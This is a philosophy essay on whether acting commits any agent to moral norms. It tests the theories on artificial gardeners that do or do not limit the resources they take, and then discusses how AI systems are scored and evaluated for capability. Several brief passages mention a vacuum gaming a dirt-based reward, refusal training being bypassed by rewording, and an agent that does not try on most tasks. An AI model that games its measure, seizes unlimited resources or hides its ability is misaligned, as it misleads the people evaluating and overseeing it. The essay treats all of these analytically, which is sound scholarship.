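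Action therefore has the constitutive aim of knowing what one is doing. Since aims give reasons, agents have a reason to do what makes sense to them. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman specifies that an agent's first aim is to know what he is doing now, and that he achieves this mainly by knowing just beforehand what he is about to do.

Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, finds it contrived to say that a hungry person making a sandwich desires self-knowledge. He prefers a version that relies on intentions instead, understood as beliefs that make themselves true, but he doubts that one too. The lock on his front door is so complicated that he does not know what he is doing when he works it, yet he reliably gets the door open. He concludes that people can control their actions without the self-knowledge that Velleman describes. But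 he does know that he is unlocking the door, even if he doesn't know how, and that may be all the self-knowledge that Velleman's account requires.

If Velleman is right, the limited gardener does well. It expects to stop at 10 units, it stops, and it knows why. Taking an eleventh unit would puzzle it. But the unlimited gardener also understands why it keeps taking more, and Street's Caligula understands why he tortures people.

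Velleman holds that the aim of self-understanding supports norms that favour morality without requiring it. People have to make sense to one another to interact, so over time they settle into shared ways of behaving that are more open and more mutual. This gives an agent that depends on others some reason to be someone they can understand, but it gives a gardener that works alone much less reason.

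### Korsgaard on self-constitution

Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) begins with the difference between a twitch, which comes from some part of a person, and an action, which comes from the person as a whole. In Leffler's reconstruction, she argues that this difference commits every agent to Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal law. A maxim describes doing something for some end, such as going to the kitchen to get coffee.

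1. To act, an agent must make herself the cause of what happens.
2. To do that, she must be unified. If she wants both to walk and to work, she needs a principle for choosing between the two desires, and she must identify with it. Otherwise the principle is one more force inside her, and she is only watching the forces fight.
3. To be unified, she must act on universal maxims, meaning ones she would apply in every similar case unless she had a good reason to change them. If she could drop a maxim after one use for no reason, nothing would distinguish her from whichever desire happened to be moving her.
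4. Acting on universal maxims is what the categorical imperative requires.

On Korsgaard's account, acting involves a principle that already specifies what the agent is to do, so she does not need the premise that aims give reasons.

Leffler, following Elijah Millgram, rejects the third step. A policy, a commitment or a lasting desire also covers more than one occasion, and any of these could make an action the agent's own without applying to every similar case. People also do things on a whim, and we still count these as actions rather than twitches.

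Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes less than it seems to. The limited gardener's maxim is to leave alone any unit beyond the tenth in order to stay within its limit, while the unlimited gardener's maxim is to take any unit it can get in order to tend more plots. Each follows its maxim every time, so both are fully unified.

Korsgaard accepts that the formal principle requires nothing definite until we specify whom the maxims must work for. She argues that they must work for all rational beings living together, because reasons are public rather than private to each person. With that addition, the unlimited gardener's maxim faces a problem, since two gardeners cannot both take all 1,000 units. Everybody could follow the limited gardener's maxim.

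So the moral content comes mainly from the claim that reasons are public, which is no easier to establish than the external reasons that constitutivists hoped to do without. Korsgaard has also argued that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity, and therefore everyone else's. Street replies, and Leffler agrees, that we can imagine creatures rather like bees that value the other members of their community but not themselves.

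### Katsafanas on power

Katsafanas takes the aim of action from Friedrich Nietzsche, who called it the will to power. "Power" has an unusual meaning here, so this theory may not condemn the limited gardener, although it sounds the most likely to.

He proposes two aims. The first is what he calls agential activity, which an agent achieves if she approves of her action and would still approve if she knew more about what motivated it. Someone who deliberately snubs an acquaintance may meet this condition, while someone who avoids the acquaintance out of an anxiety she hasn't noticed may not. This aim doesn't specify what to approve of, so most of the theory's content comes from the second aim, which is to encounter and overcome resistance.

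The argument for the second aim depends on drives, such as hunger or aggression. *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (Katsafanas, 2013) describes a drive as a disposition that affects how a person evaluates things. A hungry person, for example, finds food more appealing. A drive aims at an activity, and particular objects are only occasions for that activity. Many different meals can satisfy hunger for a while, but it returns. Because no object satisfies a drive permanently, acting on one means continually looking for new objects and therefore new obstacles. If drives motivate all human actions, all human actions aim at meeting and overcoming resistance.

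Since aims give reasons, people have a reason to seek obstacles to overcome. The first aim reinforces this reason. If an agent would still approve of her action after learning what moves her, she has to approve of seeking obstacles, because that is part of what moves her every time she acts. She also has to reject values that conflict with seeking them.

Leffler explains power in this sense as intentionally succeeding in understanding or using something that resists the agent, or becoming able to use it. In his example, a man learning the guitar gains power over it as he masters scales and the fretboard.

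Overcoming resistance differs from controlling resources in three ways. It is an activity, whereas an agent can hold resources while doing nothing. Agents usually want resources as a means, whereas Katsafanas thinks people seek resistance in whatever else they pursue. And resources often remove resistance. If the guitarist bought a machine that played perfectly at the touch of a button, he would have more control over the music but no difficulty left to overcome.

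Suppose the limited gardener uses its 10 units to cultivate 20 plots of stony ground, while the unlimited gardener finds the other 990 units unguarded and tends 2,000 plots of soft soil without effort. The unlimited gardener has a hundred times as many resources, but the limited gardener has overcome more resistance. Its limit adds to the difficulty, much as a sonnet's rules do for a poet. The result could be reversed if the neighbours resisted. Katsafanas's standard could count against a limited gardener that finished its 20 plots and then sat idle for ever, but the gardener would fix this by growing a more difficult crop with the same 10 units.

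The premise about drives is doubtful. Katsafanas cites evidence that people get the most satisfaction from challenges that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. Leffler points out that this shows only that some activities provide lasting satisfaction, not that every action aims at a challenge. Ordinary desires, some of them hard to satisfy, would also explain the evidence. Even if the premise is true, it is about human beings. An artificial gardener might act without any drives, in which case Katsafanas would have found a standard for people but not for agents in general.

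### Gewirth's argument for rights

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), did not look for a hidden aim. He asked what anyone who acts for a purpose must accept about the conditions of acting, and argued that it includes other people's rights:

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I could not achieve purposes in general without freedom, meaning control over my own behaviour, and well-being, which includes life and health.
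3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that I have a right to them, and that other people ought not to interfere with them.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

If this is correct, the unlimited gardener contradicts itself when it takes units that its neighbours need in order to live.

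Critics dispute the step from the third claim to the fourth. If I need my freedom, I will want other people not to interfere with it, and I may fight them if they do. It doesn't follow that they ought not to interfere. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. Williams argued similarly in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent can oppose interference without claiming that others have a reason to hold back.

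Gewirth replied that the "ought" in the fourth step expresses only the agent's own point of view, given what it needs. But if so, the sixth step shows only that every agent will make the same demand from its own point of view. The unlimited gardener can agree that its neighbours must demand their units back without changing what it does.

More recently, Michael Smith has also tried to derive concern for others from an agent's concern for itself. In Leffler's account, Smith argues that an ideally coherent agent must want not to interfere with its own future reasoning, since wishful thinking would make it incoherent. Smith then extends this desire to other agents' reasoning, partly because he thinks it would be arbitrary to care only about one's own. Sobel's answer to Nagel applies here too, because a stranger, unlike an agent's future self, is a different agent.

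Gewirth's argument implies that every agent has a reason to want some resources, because agents need things to act. But what an agent needs depends partly on its purposes. The limited gardener has the 10 units it needs, and an eleventh would defeat one of its purposes.

### Can there be bad actions?

If something must meet a standard to be an action, then no action can fail to meet it. Silverstein traces this problem to Aristotle, whom Korsgaard follows. Aristotle thought that the ability to chop makes something an axe and also makes it a good one. He accepted that a blind eye is an eye in name only. By the same reasoning, a ladder that nobody can climb is a heap of wood rather than a bad ladder. And if acting is constituting oneself as a unified agent, then someone who fails to do so hasn't acted at all, so she can't have acted badly. The critic can say only that she is not one of us, which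 Peter Railton calls "xenophobia, not criticism".

Most philosophers think that a norm must be possible to violate, and Korsgaard relied on this when she criticised instrumentalists. In "Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error" (2004), Lavin questions this assumption. Kant described a holy will that could never act against the moral law, and such a will still seems to act well. But even if Lavin's doubts are justified, a standard that no agent can fail would be useless for judging the gardeners, because each would meet it just by acting.

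Korsgaard's solution is that action comes in degrees. A bad action unifies the agent poorly, and is to that extent less of an action. Silverstein has two objections. First, a belief can be completely false and still be fully a belief, but on Korsgaard's view a completely bad action could not be fully an action. Second, since the standard applies only to actions, the worse someone behaves, the less the standard applies to her.

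It is better to distinguish having an aim from achieving it. A beginner who loses in four moves has played chess as fully as the winner, because she was trying to win. Similarly, Silverstein suggests that an object's function may depend partly on what its maker intended, so a useless ladder is still a ladder because someone built it for climbing. In a constitutivist theory, however, the agent itself must have the aim, and a purpose assigned by its maker cannot substitute for it.

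This solution creates what Katsafanas calls the maximisation problem. Constitutivists usually want to say that an action is better the more fully it achieves the aim. But a person can aim to learn about quantum physics and be content with a popular book, and she can aim to understand herself and be content with understanding very little. If acting requires only that an agent aims at some self-understanding, or some unity, then acting doesn't commit her to getting as much as she can. Katsafanas thinks that Velleman and Korsgaard both move from "some" to "as much as possible" without justification. His own theory faces a similar question, because a drive that never ends gives a person a reason to keep meeting resistance, but not obviously to meet as much of it as she can.

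The maximisation problem would also affect a constitutivist who claimed that every action aims at acquiring resources. The limited gardener has this aim and achieves it by acquiring 10 units. To find fault with the gardener, the constitutivist would have to show that every agent aims to have as many resources as possible, and agents like the limited gardener are evidence against that.

### How much follows from acting

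Constitutivists can derive more substantive norms by starting with a richer account of action. Katsafanas compares this to defining driving as operating a vehicle while trying to obey the law. That definition would easily show that every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but it is wrong, because people can drive without caring about the law. The correct definition, on which driving is just operating a vehicle, doesn't imply that every driver has this reason.

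Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, reports that critics accuse constitutivists of using two definitions of action. The critics say constitutivists argue that nobody can avoid acting, which is plausible if action is any intentional behaviour, but then derive their norms from a special kind of action that an agent could avoid while still behaving intentionally. A separate debate concerns whether an agent could do without this special kind of action altogether.

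Millgram doubts that action has a single nature to discover. He suggests that actions, like games, may have no one feature in common. He also compares theories of action to styles of computer programming. Programmers had to invent structured programming, and it would be a mistake to argue that all programs are structured by nature. Ways of organising action may likewise be inventions. Walden replies that the failure of existing theories doesn't prove that no better one is coming. That is fair, but constitutivists still have to produce one, and this is harder if it has to cover very different agents.

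The table applies the proposed standards to the two gardeners as originally described, with each working alone.

| Standard | Limited gardener | Unlimited gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the means to one's ends | Passes | Passes |
| Understanding what one is doing | Passes if it knows why it stops | Passes if it knows why it continues |
| Acting on universal maxims | Passes | Passes |
| Acting on maxims that everyone could follow | Passes | Fails |
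| Overcoming resistance | Depends on how hard its 20 plots are to tend | Depends on how hard the units are to seize and the plots to tend |
| Respecting others' freedom and well-being | Passes | Fails if the neighbours need their units |

Both gardeners meet the standards that follow most easily from acting. The unlimited gardener fails only standards that depend on disputed steps from one agent's concerns to everyone's. None of these standards involves counting units or plots.

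Agents with stranger goals can meet these standards just as well. Street's man who lives to count blades of grass can know exactly what he is doing, count by the same rule every day, and even choose a windy meadow to make the counting harder. Street thinks that valuing something commits a person to coherence among her values but not to any particular value, which would explain why such a man can meet the standards.

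### Goodness as a member of a kind

Aristotle and later philosophers in his tradition judge living things as members of their kinds. An oak with weak roots is a poor oak, regardless of what anyone wants from it. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot applied this idea to human conduct. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective as a wolf, and she thought that a person who ignores other people's claims is defective in a similar way. By then she had abandoned her earlier view that a villain need not be irrational.

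Katsafanas objects that someone could accept all this and still ask why they should care about being a defective human being. Ventham (2025), in *Agency as Normative Kind*, replies that Aristotelians can give the same answer as constitutivists. Aristotle held that people do everything else for the sake of flourishing, or happiness. For example, Ventham makes porridge to fuel his running, runs to stay fit, and wants to stay fit to enjoy an active old age, which will make him happy. It would be odd to ask why he wants to be happy. If every action aims at flourishing, then nobody can fail to care about it, and flourishing is a constitutive aim. Ventham concludes that constitutivism is Aristotelianism in clearer language rather than a new theory.

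Ventham also proposes that Aristotelians can allow for bad action by holding that a defective agent always aims to act on rational principles but succeeds only to some degree, sometimes hardly at all. The same distinction between aiming and achieving explains how someone can play chess badly. If being defective instead meant being unable to act on rational principles at all, defective people would not be people, which is absurd.

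Ventham is right that the two theories can have the same structure, but the argument from flourishing to virtue is missing a step. The argument is that all agents aim to flourish, that flourishing requires the virtues, and that all agents therefore aim to cultivate the virtues. But a patient can aim to recover without aiming to take the drug that recovery requires, if he has never heard of it.

The theories can also share a structure but disagree about which kind matters. Walden observes that he is an organism, a mammal, a primate and a social animal, and that a person who wants to be a hermit can ask why belonging to a social species should stop him. Constitutivists choose the kind "agent" because only an agent can ask how to live. But little follows from being an agent, because the kind is broad enough to include the hermit, the man counting grass and both gardeners.

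A narrower kind would provide a more demanding standard. For a wolf or a human being, that kind is a species with a characteristic way of life. An artificial gardener has no species, so its most natural narrower kind is something like "gardening machine of this model", and what makes a good one depends on what the designer built it to do. That standard would be external, because it comes from an assigned purpose, and the limited gardener would meet it.

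## Whether the aims of agency bind a being that could do without them

Even if little follows from being an agent, constitutivists think that what does follow has special authority, because nobody can act without having the aim it comes from. Leffler's "New Shmagency Worries" (2019) describes a reason with authority as one that an agent cannot legitimately ignore just because she wants something else. David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) argues that the aim of action cannot provide such reasons. Enoch accepts, for the sake of argument, whatever constitutivists say that aim is, and asks why anyone should care about it.

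### Why be an agent?

Enoch's objection starts from chess. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, illustrates it with a player whose best move is to advance her rook, but who is in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook is still the correct chess move, but she ought to leave. The aim of chess gives her a reason to advance the rook only if she has a reason to play, and the rules of chess can't determine whether she does.

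Enoch thinks the same is true of agency:

1. The constitutive aim of an activity gives someone reasons only if she has a reason to take part in that activity.
2. So the constitutive aim of agency gives someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.
3. The aim of agency cannot supply this reason, because it has no authority over anyone until she has the reason.
4. So at least one reason must come from somewhere else, and constitutivism cannot explain where all reasons come from.

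Enoch illustrates the argument with a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the constitutive aim. Suppose Velleman is right that every action aims at self-understanding, and imagine a third gardener that tends 20 plots as competently as the limited gardener but has no interest in understanding what it is doing. On Velleman's theory, this gardener is not an agent. If we told it so, it could reply, as Enoch's shmagent does, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like."

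Changing the aim doesn't help, because we can always imagine a being that lacks the new one. Looking for a broader activity that includes both agency and shmagency doesn't help either. Ferrero (2009) points out in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* that we could then imagine a being indifferent to that activity too.

Enoch allows that there may be a good reason to be an agent. But if that reason comes from independent value, for example, constitutivists need the kind of external reason they hoped to avoid. Without such a reason, they can establish only conditional claims, such as that *if* the third gardener has a reason to be an agent, it has a reason to understand itself.

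### Ferrero on asking from outside

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has a wider "jurisdiction", because playing chess, giving up chess and choosing between chess and dinner are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player can stop playing to think about whether to continue, but someone thinking about whether to go on being an agent is still exercising agency, because they are weighing reasons for action.

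A shmagent that sincerely asks for a reason, and would respond to a good one, is already an agent. If it is indifferent to reasons, it isn't really asking for one, so its words pose no challenge.

Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents, for example by falling asleep or by suicide. But someone deciding whether to take a sleeping pill is looking for a good enough reason to take it, and if she decides to, she has to find the pill and swallow it, so she is still an agent until it works.

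Enoch had anticipated part of this reply. He suggested that a person who cannot leave agency might still take part in it under protest, without accepting its aims as her own. People can do this with games. For example, someone forced at gunpoint to play chess may make excellent moves without caring about checkmate. Ferrero says this person is only pretending to play chess. But pretending is itself an intentional action, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent.

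Ferrero's argument works because he assumes so little about agency, which he takes to be roughly the capacity to act in response to reasons and to ask for and give them. If the third gardener does all this without wanting to understand itself, then it is an agent in Ferrero's sense, and Velleman is wrong about what agency requires. Ferrero accepts this consequence because he is defending constitutivism as a strategy, not any particular theory of what agents aim at.

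Ferrero also doesn't claim to have shown that anyone has a reason to be an agent. Agents have to use agency's own standards to decide whether they have such a reason, and the answer might be no. A chess player who finds that she has conclusive reason not to play can stop, but an agent who found that she had no reason to be an agent couldn't stop for that reason without acting as an agent one more time. Ferrero takes this as further evidence that agency is not like a game.

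### Silverstein on reasons for non-agents

Silverstein also defends constitutivism, but he thinks it is a mistake to call agency inescapable. By analogy, he must be in his office to do anything that gets him out of it, yet he can easily leave and can sensibly ask whether he should. Even real inescapability might not help constitutivism, since a person falling from a great height has no use for reasons for or against falling.

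Silverstein argues instead that "Why be an agent?" can mean two things, depending on whom it is about. Asked about an agent, the question makes sense and can be urgent, as when a soldier must decide whether to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The aim of action can help answer such questions, and sometimes it favours giving up agency. If all action aimed at pleasure, for example, an agent might get more pleasure by ceasing to pursue it. Silverstein doesn't see this as a threat, because a standard can keep its authority even when following it leads someone to a state in which it no longer applies.

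Silverstein thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a non-agent has a reason to become an agent, because only a being that can act for reasons can have reasons to act. A sleeper becomes an agent again every morning but doesn't wake up for a reason, so it would be absurd to insist that he has a reason to wake up. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for "shmaction" instead. Silverstein answers that one could just as well announce that rocks perform "ractions", which would not show that there are reasons for raction.

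On his view, an agent doesn't first need a reason to be an agent. To be a reason for action is to be related in the right way to the aim of action.

This last claim needs more support than the rest of his argument provides. An externalist can agree that only agents have reasons but hold that those reasons come from independent value. The soldier's reason to throw himself on the grenade may simply be that it will save his comrades, whatever the aim of action is. Even in chess, reasons from outside the game can bear on how to play it. Someone who has bet her home that she will lose the game has a strong reason to play badly. Silverstein shows that a non-agent may have no reason to become an agent, but he doesn't show that all of an agent's reasons come from the aim of action.

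### Doing without a reason to be an agent

Constitutivists can also concede that the shmagent's question makes sense. A being that could think but not act might wonder, out of philosophical curiosity, whether agents have any reason to be agents. Constitutivists who give this reply accept that the answer might be no, but deny that this would undermine their view.

The argument relies on a general point about explanation. A tomato is red partly because of how its skin reflects light, and we can accept this without finding another red thing that makes it red. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why certain considerations are reasons for agents, even if there is no further reason to be an agent.

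Finding a reason to be an agent wouldn't help constitutivists. If the reason came from the aim of agency, they would have to explain how, as they do for every other reason. If it came from anywhere else, their theory would be incomplete. So it is hard to see why lacking one should count against their theory.

This is the best of the three replies, because it rejects Enoch's assumption that a standard has authority only if there is a prior reason to accept it. But Enoch had some grounds for that assumption. Suppose a man invents a game of stealing food from children and then cannot stop playing. The game has rules, and some thefts are better moves than others, but the game gives him no reason to steal. Constitutivists need to explain why the aim of agency gives people reasons when the aim of this game does not. They had to explain this before Enoch objected, so his objection may not have made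 their task harder, but answering it doesn't complete the task.

### Enoch on inescapability and authority

Enoch answered Ferrero and Velleman in *Shmagency revisited* (2011) by arguing that inescapability doesn't matter. He thinks inferring "You should do this" from "You inescapably do this" is no better than inferring it from "You actually do this".

His example is his own patriotism, which he rejects as morally unjustified. He is still moved by the flag, the national anthem and the success of his country's tennis team. He has tried to stop caring about these things and failed. Even if he can never stop, it doesn't follow that he should care.

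He also complained that his critics had treated the shmagent as an opponent to refute, when it was only a way of presenting a problem that we all face. He compared the shmagent to a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that writing papers is intellectually corrupting. She may be a hypocrite, but if her argument is good, other people who write papers still have to answer it.

The patriot can judge his patriotism by moral standards that he trusts more, whereas an agent who asks whether to be an agent has, on Ferrero's account, no other standards to use. But this difference shows at most that agents cannot consistently reject the standards of agency. Those standards might still lack the authority that agents must grant them. Ferrero acknowledges a similar worry, which he traces to Barry Stroud. In 1968, Stroud argued that we cannot establish how the world is just by showing what we must believe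 to think at all. Ferrero suspects that the problem may be less serious for practical reason, and that a result nobody could rationally doubt would be strong enough.

Enoch's point therefore defeats any constitutivist who tries to derive authority from inescapability alone. It is less damaging to Ferrero, who, as Leffler observes, uses inescapability only to block challenges to agency from outside and leaves constitutivists free to explain agency's authority another way. Silverstein doesn't appeal to inescapability at all.

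### Thin and rich agency

Evan Tiffany's "Why Be an Agent?" (2012) objects to the inescapability reply with the charge that constitutivists use two definitions of action. Tiffany accepts that nobody can coherently challenge agency from outside, but thinks this holds only for a thin kind of agency, something like the ability to act for reasons, from which few norms follow. If agency also requires a commitment to the categorical imperative, someone without that commitment could apparently still ask for reasons, including reasons to be that richer kind of agent.

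The unlimited gardener might do this. If it asks what it has reason to do, it shows that it is an agent in the thin sense, but it can still refuse to follow maxims that would work for everybody.

Leffler objects that Tiffany assumes what he needs to prove. Constitutivists usually say that only one kind of agency is relevant and that it is rich from the start. If Korsgaard is right, anything that acts for reasons is already committed to the categorical imperative, so there is no thinner kind of agent that could avoid it.

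That is a fair account of Korsgaard's claim, but she has the burden of proof, and Leffler himself rejects a step in her argument. Unless a constitutivist can show that even the thinnest agent has the richer commitments, Tiffany is entitled to treat the two kinds of agency as separate.

### Martians and imperfect advisers

Leffler thinks one version of the objection succeeds. He describes Martian shmagents that are much more sophisticated than a parrot. They are intelligent and well informed, and ordinary beliefs and desires produce their behaviour. Universal maxims play no part in their psychology, so on Korsgaard's theory they never act. But a Martian deciding what to do picks out facts that seem to count for or against each option, weighs them, and reaches a conclusion.

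The Martian seems to have reasons, or something that plays the same role. It also has a stake in whether it becomes an agent, because different norms would then apply to it. So a being that is not an agent can ask Enoch's question and care about the answer. Leffler adds that we should want a single explanation for all reasons of this kind. If constitutivism can't explain the Martian's reasons, it is probably wrong about ours.

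Martians deliberate in much the same way we do, so it seems better to admit that they are agents than to insist, as Silverstein does about squirrels, that they don't act for reasons at all. If Martians are agents, Korsgaard's theory of agency is false, but a constitutivist theory that requires less of agents could survive. Leffler's example is therefore strongest against the theories that derive the most from agency.

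Some constitutivists avoid the problem by basing reasons on an ideal of agency that real agents need not meet. In Smith's version, a person's reasons depend on what she would want if she functioned perfectly as an agent. Leffler thinks this approach might even account for the Martians' reasons.

Leffler then asks why we should listen only to a perfect adviser, when a knife doesn't have to be perfectly sharp to cut bread. Suppose an adviser prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne, but prefers spaghetti Bolognese to all three. Her preferences are incoherent, but that doesn't change what she recommends for dinner. Leffler calls such advisers "shmideal". Katsafanas's maximisation problem is similar, because knowing what an agent aims at, or what makes an agent good, doesn't tell us how much success is enough.

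### Aims that seem beside the point

Sergio Tenenbaum agrees that the appeal to inescapability defeats some versions of Enoch's objection, but in *Formalism and constitutivism in Kantian practical philosophy* (2019) he argues that it leaves another worry unanswered. Constitutivism seems to alienate people from the moral norms it says they must follow, because it doesn't adequately explain how the norms of agency relate to people's particular ends.

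Suppose a man visits a friend in hospital because she is lonely. A constitutivist tells him that her loneliness is a reason to go because going will help him understand himself, or be a unified agent. He might agree that he has this aim, and even be glad to have it, but still think it has little to do with why the visit matters. Unlike the reluctant patriot, who disapproves of what moves him, he approves of both aims but cannot see how one supports the other.

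Tenenbaum thinks an interpretation of Kant's formalism can avoid this problem. Kant held that the moral law governs the form of a person's willing, and does not simply give her one more thing to want. A comparison with grammar may help. Someone who speaks grammatically is usually trying to tell people something, and grammar is part of how she does it, not a second aim. If the norms of agency are like grammar in this way, they need not compete with the man's concern for his friend.

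It is less clear that this would help Velleman or Katsafanas, who hold that agents have an aim in addition to their particular ends. A purely formal norm also does not by itself require anything definite, as Korsgaard accepts.

### What constitutivists can still say

If an agent has a constitutive aim, constitutivists can judge how well it achieves that aim, and the agent cannot escape the judgement by giving up the aim unless it also stops acting. Enoch can accept this, but he disputes whether an agent that does badly by this standard is ignoring a reason. Silverstein thinks it is, because in his view reasons consist in a relation to the aim of action. To settle the matter, constitutivists would need to explain how an aim can create a reason, since Raz doubted that any intention could.

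A standard can be hard to reject even if its authority is conditional. Bratman argues that the norms of planning apply to people who have a reason to govern their own lives. Someone could reject those norms only by giving up long-term projects and most forms of cooperation. Few people would want to do that, but a being with one short task and nobody to work with might lose very little.

The inescapability reply applies only to beings that are already agents. Ferrero doubts that it makes sense to ask for a reason to become an agent, because there is no agent to make the choice until the change is complete. The reply therefore gives us no grounds for calling the third gardener irrational. If it lacks the constitutive aim, the standard doesn't apply to it, however well it tends its plots. The same may be true of some artificial systems. If every agent aimed to gain resources without limit and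 the limited gardener did not, the standard wouldn't apply to that gardener either.

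## How AI systems are scored, and whether they have goals of their own

Engineers decide what they want a system to do, choose a way to measure that, and see how well the system does. This is an external standard, usually based on an assigned purpose. Engineers seldom ask whether the system has the constitutive aim of agency before they score it.

### Performance measures

In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their standard AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. Its actions take the environment through a series of states, and a performance measure scores that series. They define a rational agent as one that picks the action it can expect to score best, given what it has perceived and what it knew at the start.

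Scoring an agent by a performance measure resembles expected utility theory, except that the measure typically records what the designer wants rather than what the agent prefers. *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on the chapter, gives as the reason that machines have no desires of their own. It adds that a machine may not even represent the measure by which people judge it.

The textbook gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that moves between two squares and sucks up any dirt it finds. If it earns a point for each clean square at each moment, a cleaner that shuttles back and forth forever is rational, because no other cleaner has a higher expected score. If it also loses a point for each move, the same cleaner is irrational, because it should stop once both squares are clean. "Rational" in this sense describes how well behaviour fits a measure that somebody chose, so an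 engineer can call the shuttling cleaner irrational without disagreeing with a Humean who says that it has no goals to fail at.

Russell and Norvig want the measure to depend on the state of the environment, not on the agent's opinion of how it did. Otherwise an agent could score perfectly by deluding itself, like a person who misses out on a Nobel Prize and then decides he never wanted one. This is a good reason not to let agents judge their own success, but it doesn't count against the own-goal standard, because an observer can count the limited gardener's plots and units whatever the gardener believes about them.

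A performance measure can also fail to capture what the designer wanted. If the cleaner earns points for the amount of dirt it collects, its best plan is to clean the floor, dump the dirt out and clean it up again. This plan is rational by the performance measure, but it doesn't keep the floor clean, which was the designer's purpose. Russell and Norvig advise designers to reward the result they want, such as a clean floor, rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it.

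### Universal intelligence

A performance measure for vacuum cleaners can't compare a vacuum cleaner with a chess computer. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single measure for every possible agent. They began by collecting psychologists' definitions of intelligence, which disagree about whose goals matter. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill at achieving whatever you want in life, which is an internal standard. Anne Anastasi defined it as the combination of abilities needed to survive and advance in a particular culture, which is an external standard.

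Legg and Hutter took the common idea to be an ability to achieve goals in many different environments. To make this exact, they suppose that the environment sends the agent a number, called the reward, that indicates how good its situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum includes every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

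The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Agents that make simple guesses should therefore tend to score well. No general method exists for computing K, so nobody can calculate the score exactly, and Legg and Hutter offer it as a definition of intelligence rather than a practical test.

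The following example uses three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. The able agent could earn all the reward in any of them but cares about reward only in C. The weaker agent always tries its best and earns half the reward in each.

| | Weight | Able agent's reward | Weaker agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Environment B | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
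| Environment C | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

The weaker agent scores three and a half times as much as the able one. If the able agent had pursued reward everywhere, it would have scored 0.875, twice the weaker agent's score.

Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher. The able agent also scores low, but from a lack of interest rather than a lack of ability, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

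Legg and Hutter noticed that an agent might have no desire to use its intelligence, but replied that its intelligence would then be unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence. That is reasonable if we are choosing a machine to buy for a job. But the able agent's intelligence is at least partly observable, since the agent does perfectly in environment C. Its intelligence may also matter a great deal in practice, because an agent with no interest in a task could become interested later.

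Universal intelligence is an internal standard for an agent that wants reward above all, and an external standard for other agents. Suppose an environment gives reward in proportion to the number of tended plots, with the full reward of 1 for all 2,000. The limited gardener would get 0.01 there, the same 1% as before. The formula's sum also includes an environment that rewards only plots tended with 10 units or fewer, where the limited gardener would get the full reward. But the weight of that environment depends on how long it takes to describe, not on what the gardener wants. Mentioning the limit probably makes the description a little longer, so this environment would count for less than the first.

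### Unable or unwilling

Evaluators of today's AI systems face the same ambiguity whenever a system does badly. Harding and Sharadin (2024) address it in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* by borrowing an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would succeed when she tried. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried.

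One account explains what it is for a model to try to do something without assuming that the model has a will. On this account, a model is trying to do something if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing it. The proposed test is to change the input. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should change its answer if we replace 23 with 24, but not if we ask for "the sum of" the two numbers instead of using a plus sign.

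The test excludes answers that are correct only by coincidence. For example, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will be right by coincidence. Changing the question to 24 + 34 exposes this, because the model will still output 57. A memorised correct answer is a similar coincidence, which can be exposed by asking a question the model has never seen.

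Under the test, a person or model can also fail at a task despite being able to do it. Harding and Sharadin point out that a person who can tell a genuine Ming vase from a forgery may fail to do so in bad light, and that a model's performance likewise depends on how it is asked. Models trained to refuse harmful requests will often comply if the user words the request to get around that training. The new wording does not give the model a new capability, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model is unable to help.

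Harding and Sharadin propose that evaluators pose many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs on which the model was not trying, and check how reliably it succeeded on the rest. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds when trying under at least one set of conditions. For the able agent, this procedure would discard the results from environments A and B and leave only a perfect result in C.

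That is better than a score of 0.125, but it doesn't show what the agent could do in A and B. Read literally, "if it tries, it succeeds" would be true for every task of something that never tries. Harding and Sharadin warn against attributing an ability to a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. Evaluators would have to find conditions in which the agent does try in A and B. One way is to pay it for pursuing a goal, as Arbital imagines, if the agent wants anything the evaluators can offer.

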